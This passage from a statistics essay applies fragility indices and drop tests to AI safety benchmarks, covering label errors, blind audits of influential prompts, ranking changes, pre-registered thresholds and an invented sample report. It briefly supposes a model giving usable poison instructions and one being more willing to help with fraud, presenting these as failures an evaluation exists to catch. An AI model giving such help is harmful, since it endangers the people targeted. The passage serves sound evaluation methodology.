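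Alexander, Baer and colleagues defended the index in *Fragility measures for typical cases* (November 2026). They accept that it is conceptually close to the p-value, since both depend on what would have happened if patients' outcomes had been different, but they think a count of patients is easier to understand than a probability. Requiring the index to be above some positive number also makes the significance test stricter and reduces false positives, which they consider useful because later studies so often reverse medical findings. A lower p-value threshold would also be stricter, so the best argument for the index is that people understand it more easily.

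They concede that the patients whose outcomes change can be very unusual. In their simulated trial of 800 people, 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 controls have an event, and the difference isn't significant. Changing seven outcomes makes it significant, but all seven have to come from the 15 controls who had an event, who make up under 2% of the participants.

To fix this, they consider all possible groups of patients of a given size. The new index is the smallest size at which more than half of the groups contain patients whose changed outcomes would reverse the result. In the simulated trial, a calculation from the same figures raises the count from 7 to about 18. A drop test could use a similar measure to show whether a reversal depends on a few rare items or on many ordinary ones.

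### Do fragile results fail to replicate?

If fragile results failed more often in new studies, fragility would be useful as a warning. There is very little direct evidence on this.

The best-known case is LIMIT-2, a trial of intravenous magnesium for 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks. Magnesium appeared to reduce deaths by 24% (p = 0.04), but three years later a trial of more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. Walsh and colleagues calculated that LIMIT-2 had a fragility index of 1, and suggest that doctors might have hesitated to act on the result if they had known this. But a p-value of 0.04 was already a reason for caution. Walsh and colleagues also chose the example after the larger trial had contradicted it, and one case chosen that way can't show how often fragile results turn out to be right.

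Some reviews, such as *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates*, assume that a small fragility index means a later trial may overturn the result. That paper does not compare the index with the results of later trials. It found a correlation of −0.86 between the index and the p-value, so the p-value alone could provide any such warning.

The economics cases don't test whether fragile findings hold up in new studies either, because Broderick and colleagues only removed data from existing ones. In Progresa, the fragile effect on better-off households was about the same in both survey rounds, but both rounds came from the same experiment, so neither independently confirms the other. The goblet-cell study argues that fragile findings may be unlikely to hold in future experiments, which is a reasonable hypothesis but still needs testing.

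The evidence about p-values is much better. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, used data from large replication projects in experimental economics, psychology and social science. They estimated how often a repeat of a published study with the same sample size would find a significant result in the same direction. A result with p = 0.05 had between a 10% and a 25% chance of replicating this way, depending on the field. In experimental economics, a result with p = 0.01 had a 40% chance, and a result needed a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance.

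These predictions matched the outcomes of replications well and were more accurate than those of prediction markets, where people bet on the results. Since the fragility index closely tracks the p-value, trials with a low index probably replicate less often, even if the index adds no information beyond the p-value.

A finding that fails to replicate can still be correct. For a result with p = 0.05 in experimental economics, Vu and Faridani estimate a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. A successful replication lowers that chance to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because the original studies were often too small to detect a real effect reliably.

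Vu and Faridani's results also give a reason to doubt that a small drop fraction predicts failure to replicate. Results with p = 0.05 were more likely to replicate in economics literatures with larger samples, where the chances were 34% for randomised trials and 43% to 50% for observational studies. They attribute most of the differences between fields to sample size. At the same p-value, a larger study generally has a smaller drop fraction, so among equally significant results, those with smaller drop fractions might replicate more often. This is weak evidence because it compares whole fields rather than individual studies.

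It also concerns repetitions under similar conditions, whereas Broderick and colleagues propose the drop test as a check on whether a finding carries over to a somewhat different population. Testing the proposal would require repeating many studies in new populations and checking whether the drop fraction predicts which findings hold, after accounting for the p-value and sample size. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test for either the drop fraction or the fragility index.

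## Inspecting the influential data and reporting the result

When a drop test reverses a conclusion, it also identifies the items responsible. Someone then has to read those items to separate broken questions and careless verdicts from the failures the evaluators wanted to catch.

### Reading without knowing which model benefits

In the running example, removing ten of the 22 prompts on which only model A failed makes A look safer than B. Reading only those ten and deleting any faulty ones would bias the comparison towards A, because all ten count in B's favour. If half of the 22 are faulty, and so are half of the 13 prompts on which only B failed, deleting the faulty prompts from the 22 alone leaves 11 against 13 and makes A look safer, but deleting them from both groups leaves 11 against six or seven, and B still looks safer.

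Readers therefore need all 35 prompts, plus a similar number on which the models got the same verdict. The extra prompts show how often faults occur across the whole benchmark, and a wrong verdict on one of them could hide a real difference between the models.

1. Hide the model names, the judge's verdicts and any sign of which items are influential, then shuffle the items.
2. Mix in a few items with known faults, to check that the readers notice them.
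3. Have at least two people independently sort each item as faulty, ambiguous or valid, and write down why.
4. Restore the names and count each category for each model.

The known faults in step 2 guard against an audit that can't find anything. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a check meant to vary the format of TruthfulQA and BBQ questions, but none of the changes reached the program that builds the final prompt, so a benchmark would look stable even if it were sensitive to format.

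Step 3 needs several readers because experts disagree about this too. For *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, three experts reviewed 155 safety cases and recommended the same action on only 93 (60%).

A language model can review the influential data first, as GPT-5.1 did with the two Chatbot Arena votes, but its objections are only a reason to look more closely. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated detector with the official scorer of a jailbreak benchmark. Where the two disagreed, human labels matched the detector 49% of the time.

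### What to do with each kind of item

A fault needs fixing in every item that has it, not only in the influential ones. If an influential prompt is missing a document, the evaluator should look for other prompts with missing documents, correct or remove them all, rescore every model and repeat the drop test. Repairs also need checking. In an experiment described in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), language models rewrote flawed TruthfulQA questions. The share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws.

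**Ambiguous items** should stay in the data, with the result reported under each reasonable reading. *LITMUS* (2026), a test of agents in real operating systems, did something similar with verdicts its judges couldn't settle, counting them all one way and then the other. This moved the overall rates by about one percentage point and didn't change the conclusions. If many items are disputed, they can go into a separate set, as in *HLE-Verified* (2026), a checked version of the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark.

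**Valid but rare items** must stay too. Suppose one of the ten influential prompts asks for help making a poison, and A gave usable instructions. That response counts the same as a rude joke in the overall rate, but it may be the most important result in the evaluation. Deleting it for being influential would hide the failure. It would be better to write 50 variations of the request and run both models on them to check whether A's answer was a fluke. The report should describe such failures separately from the average.

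### How many safety labels are wrong

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for items on which stronger models are more likely to reject the official answer. They estimated the ability of 114 models and fitted two curves to each item. In the first, the chance of giving the official answer can rise towards 100% as ability increases, and in the second it falls towards zero. They flagged an item if the second curve fitted better.

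Across seven benchmarks, 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 made these judgements by weighing other strong models' opinions, so the judgements aren't independent of the method. Land and Bikel traced the errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets, and questions with no single best answer. They treat a flag as a reason to review an item, because strong models can also agree on a wrong answer.

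Other audits relied more on people. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on automated moderation, used three human auditors, who agreed on which labels to reverse in two collections of conversations. *ATBench* (2026), a set of recorded agent runs, had people check the whole benchmark before release. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) instead used a language model with web search to check whether supposedly successful jailbreaks had produced accurate, workable instructions.

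| Data | Labels in question |
|---|---|
| RewardBench, safety | 4% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 7% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 5% to 6% |
| BeaverTails, sample | 14.7% |
| ToxicChat, sample | 14.4% |
| Four jailbreak datasets, 49 to 77 responses each | 0%, 22%, 35% and 51% |
| ATBench | 5 safe/unsafe verdicts in the whole set |

The jailbreak figures mostly reflect a stricter definition of success, and nobody has established that the original labels were wrong. For some requests, any attempt by the model to help is a failure, even if the instructions it gives don't work.

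Sometimes the fault is in the labelling rule, so removing items can't fix it. Guo and colleagues examined 44 alignment benchmarks and found such defects in several. One was supposed to measure whether a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion, but its label recorded only whether the answer was correct. In another, two automated judges with the same official instructions agreed barely more often than chance (kappa of 0.05).

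Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found that image size helps predict the answers in MSSBench, which tests whether a model can judge if a request is safe given a photograph. The unsafe photographs tended to be larger. Labeling an image unsafe if its longer side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time, matching or beating six of seven commercial models. The labels may still be correct, so someone reading the items one at a time would probably miss this pattern.

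Influential items are likely to contain more errors than the average item. In a comparison of two well-behaved models, every influential item is an apparent failure by one of them, and strong models' apparent failures are often due to mistakes in the benchmark. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 42% to 48% of the five best models' errors on an image test were on pictures that reviewers had flagged as mislabelled. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit in which experts blamed the benchmark or its grader for 148 of 152 disputed cases.

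### Whether corrections change rankings

An error that affects every model equally does not change their ranking. After the physics audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 47.0% to 75.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed ahead, though its lead grew from 0.3 to 3 points.

Model rankings can change when an error affects some models more than others. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) corrected the labels on 30 agent tasks, which cut the overall pass rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 points, and these uneven losses changed which agent scored highest, although the new leader's 1.2-point advantage wasn't significant. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites a similar result for systems that write database queries. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*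 (2026) found that removing flagged tasks raised average scores on five agent benchmarks, by roughly 13 points on one. In *KnowVis* (2026), correcting the judge's errors on 50 images moved each of five image generators by at most one place in the ranking.

There is less evidence for safety evaluations. Barrios and Barrios built a version of MSSBench with 88 pairs of similarly sized images. On this version, Qwen3.8-Flash rose from fifth to second among the commercial models, and Muse Spark 1.3 fell from second to fourth. But the two scored only 2.3 points apart, and the new version has too few pairs to resolve differences of up to 4.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on both versions.

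Land and Bikel's results also cast doubt on the first-place ranking in RewardBench 2. The leader, a Skywork reward model, gave the official answer on 78% of flagged items across several preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it to this kind of benchmark. The five RewardBench 2 subsets that Land and Bikel examined contain 139 flagged items. If the runner-up behaves like the other reward models, those items give Skywork's model an advantage of about 2.9 points, more than its two-point lead. This estimate is rough because the 78% and 38% figures don't come from RewardBench 2 alone.

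### Who repairs a benchmark

Automated audits make errors easier to find, but somebody still has to release a corrected version of the benchmark. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that one such tool found 12 defects in a science benchmark that had already passed human review, and the benchmark's authors confirmed them.

Li and colleagues interviewed five safety benchmark developers, and only one regularly updated his benchmark. The others hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing the cost and the lack of incentives. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it, and another couldn't easily get the new data he needed. The developer who updated his gave each dataset an expiry date, because he expected published prompts to end up in training data.

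Five people from the researchers' own networks can't represent the field. Still, an evaluator who finds a faulty item shouldn't count on the developer to fix it, and should publish the item's identifier, the fault and the correction alongside the result.

### How small a drop fraction should cause concern

The usual 1% is a convention. A better threshold comes from measuring how much could plausibly be wrong with the data.

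**Label errors.** Suppose a share *e* of the judge's verdicts are wrong. Two models on N items then have about 2eN wrong verdicts, and correcting each one moves the lead by one item. If all the errors favour the leader, correcting them lowers the lead by about 2eN items, so any drop fraction below about 2e is a concern. If each error is equally likely to favour either model, the errors mostly cancel, and correcting them typically moves the lead by about √(2eN) items.

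With two models, 400 prompts each and a 2% error rate, 16 verdicts are wrong. One-sided errors could easily overturn a result with a drop count of 10. Random errors would typically move the lead by four, so they probably wouldn't overturn it. Having people check a separate sample of each model's verdicts would show whether the errors are closer to one-sided or random.

**Missing data.** Unresolved verdicts could all go against the leading model. In *LITMUS*, at most 1.14% of verdicts remained unresolved. If both models in the running example were missing that share of their verdicts, the gap could move by up to 2.28 points, just enough to erase B's lead of 2.25.

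**Changes in use.** Removing 2% of the prompts has the same effect as moving 2% of the traffic away from those kinds of requests and spreading it over the rest. Real traffic can also move from those requests to ones on which the rival does better, which has twice the effect. So a comparison is at risk if the expected shift exceeds about half the drop fraction.

Evaluators can estimate the shift in usage by comparing logs from two months. If fraud requests rise from 4% to 7% of the total and no other category grows, the shift is 3 percentage points, and any drop fraction below 6% is a concern. This threshold assumes that usage shifts in the worst direction for the conclusion. When evaluators know which categories will grow, they should reweight the results to match.

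By any of these measures, 1% is often too lenient for safety data. Removing 0.9% of RewardBench 2's safety items reversed the order of two reward models, and Land and Bikel flagged 7% of the items in that subset.

### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

The running example has a drop fraction of 2.5%, so an analyst can call it robust by choosing a 2% threshold or fragile by choosing 3%. The analyst can also choose whether to remove prompts or whole categories, whether a tie counts as a reversal, and which items to call faulty. Three units of removal, two rules for ties and three thresholds already give 18 versions of the test, and some will probably support whatever conclusion the analyst prefers.

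A dated plan, written before anyone sees the models' scores, removes this freedom. It should state:

- the claim, the unit of removal and the rule for ties
- the search method and the largest removal it will try
- the threshold for concern and the measurement behind it
- what makes an item faulty, who will read the items and what happens when they disagree

Barrios and Barrios recorded the procedure and expected outcome of each analysis before running it, and they report the expectations that turned out wrong. Researchers can still add analyses later, but they should label them as exploratory and, ideally, test them on new data. Publishing the drop count whatever the outcome lets readers apply their own threshold.

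### Which remedies work

Huang and colleagues link fragile rankings to a low signal-to-noise ratio. They suggest asking voters how confident they are, using prompts that separate models better, and improving vote quality. They haven't tested these remedies, but the table uses simple arithmetic to estimate how three changes would affect the running example.

| Change | Prompts | Only A failed, only B failed | z | Drop count | Drop fraction |
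|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 22, 13 | 1.5 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Ten times as many prompts of the same kind | 4,000 | 220, 130 | 4.8 | 91 | 2.3% |
| Delete prompts on which the models agree | 35 | 22, 13 | 1.5 | 10 | 28.6% |
| Replace some of those with prompts that separate the models | 400 | 88, 52 | 3.0 | 37 | 9.3% |

Adding more items of the same kind reduces the sampling noise, narrowing the 95% interval for the gap from between −0.6 and 5.1 points to between 1.3 and 3.2. But the lead grows only in proportion to the number of items, so the drop fraction hardly changes. More items aren't always necessary. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that random samples of about 100 items gave a nearly unchanged ranking of content moderators, though that doesn't test worst-case removal.

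More discriminating items raise the signal only if they are new. Filtering out the prompts on which the models agree makes the drop fraction look eleven times better but adds no evidence. Developers often find difficult new items by keeping the ones that models fail, which also collects items with wrong labels. They should choose prompts using models outside the comparison, and check the labels first.

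Better raters raise the signal, while confidence ratings mainly lower the noise. Suppose 1,000 people vote between two models. Of these, 600 think carefully and prefer the first model by 360 to 240, while 400 guess and split evenly. The first model leads by 120 votes, so the drop count is 121. If confidence ratings identified every guess, ignoring the guesses would raise z from 3.8 to 4.9, but the lead would still be 120 and the drop count 121. If better raters replaced the guessers and voted like the other 600, the lead would rise to 200 and the drop count to 201.

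Real confidence ratings are less accurate, but they can still help. When Guo and colleagues kept only the more confident half of their detector's decisions, its median accuracy rose from 79% to 93%. In a safety evaluation, the less confident half may contain the hardest cases, so it would be better to have people review that half than to discard it.

**Reporting ties** replaces a claim that the data can't support with a weaker one. It takes no extra work and changes neither the signal nor the noise. But removing three of the 13 prompts on which only B failed would make B's lead significant, so it is safer still to claim that the gap lies within a stated margin, provided the whole interval lies within that margin.

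### A model report

The evaluation below is invented. The rules were set before it was run, and two people who didn't know which model was which read all 51 prompts that separated the models, along with 51 others.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model Q gives harmful responses less often than model P. |
| Data | 600 prompts, one response per model, one automated judge |
| Result | P 8.0%, Q 5.5%, a gap of 2.5 points (95% interval 0.2 to 4.8). Only P failed on 33 prompts and only Q on 18. |
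| Unit removed | One prompt, with both models' responses |
| Drop count | 16 prompts (2.7%) to reverse the order, 2 (0.3%) to lose significance |
| Threshold for concern | 3%, the share of faulty prompts in an earlier audit. The result is fragile by this rule. |
| Prompts on which only P failed | 6 faulty, 9 ambiguous, 18 valid. Of the valid ones, 12 concern fraud. |
| Prompts on which only Q failed | 3 faulty, 4 ambiguous, 11 valid. Of the valid ones, 1 concerns fraud. |
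| Other prompts read | 2 of 51 faulty |
| Result without the 9 faulty prompts that separated the models | Q leads by 2.0 points (95% interval −0.1 to 4.2), and the drop count is 13. |
| Result without the ambiguous prompts as well | Q still leads, by 18 prompts to 11. |
| Exploratory finding | Outside fraud, the models are almost level, with 15 failures by P alone and 14 by Q alone, not counting faulty prompts. |
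| Reworded conclusion | Q gave fewer harmful responses than P on these prompts, but the evaluation doesn't establish that Q is safer overall. P may be more willing to help with fraud, which needs testing on new prompts. |
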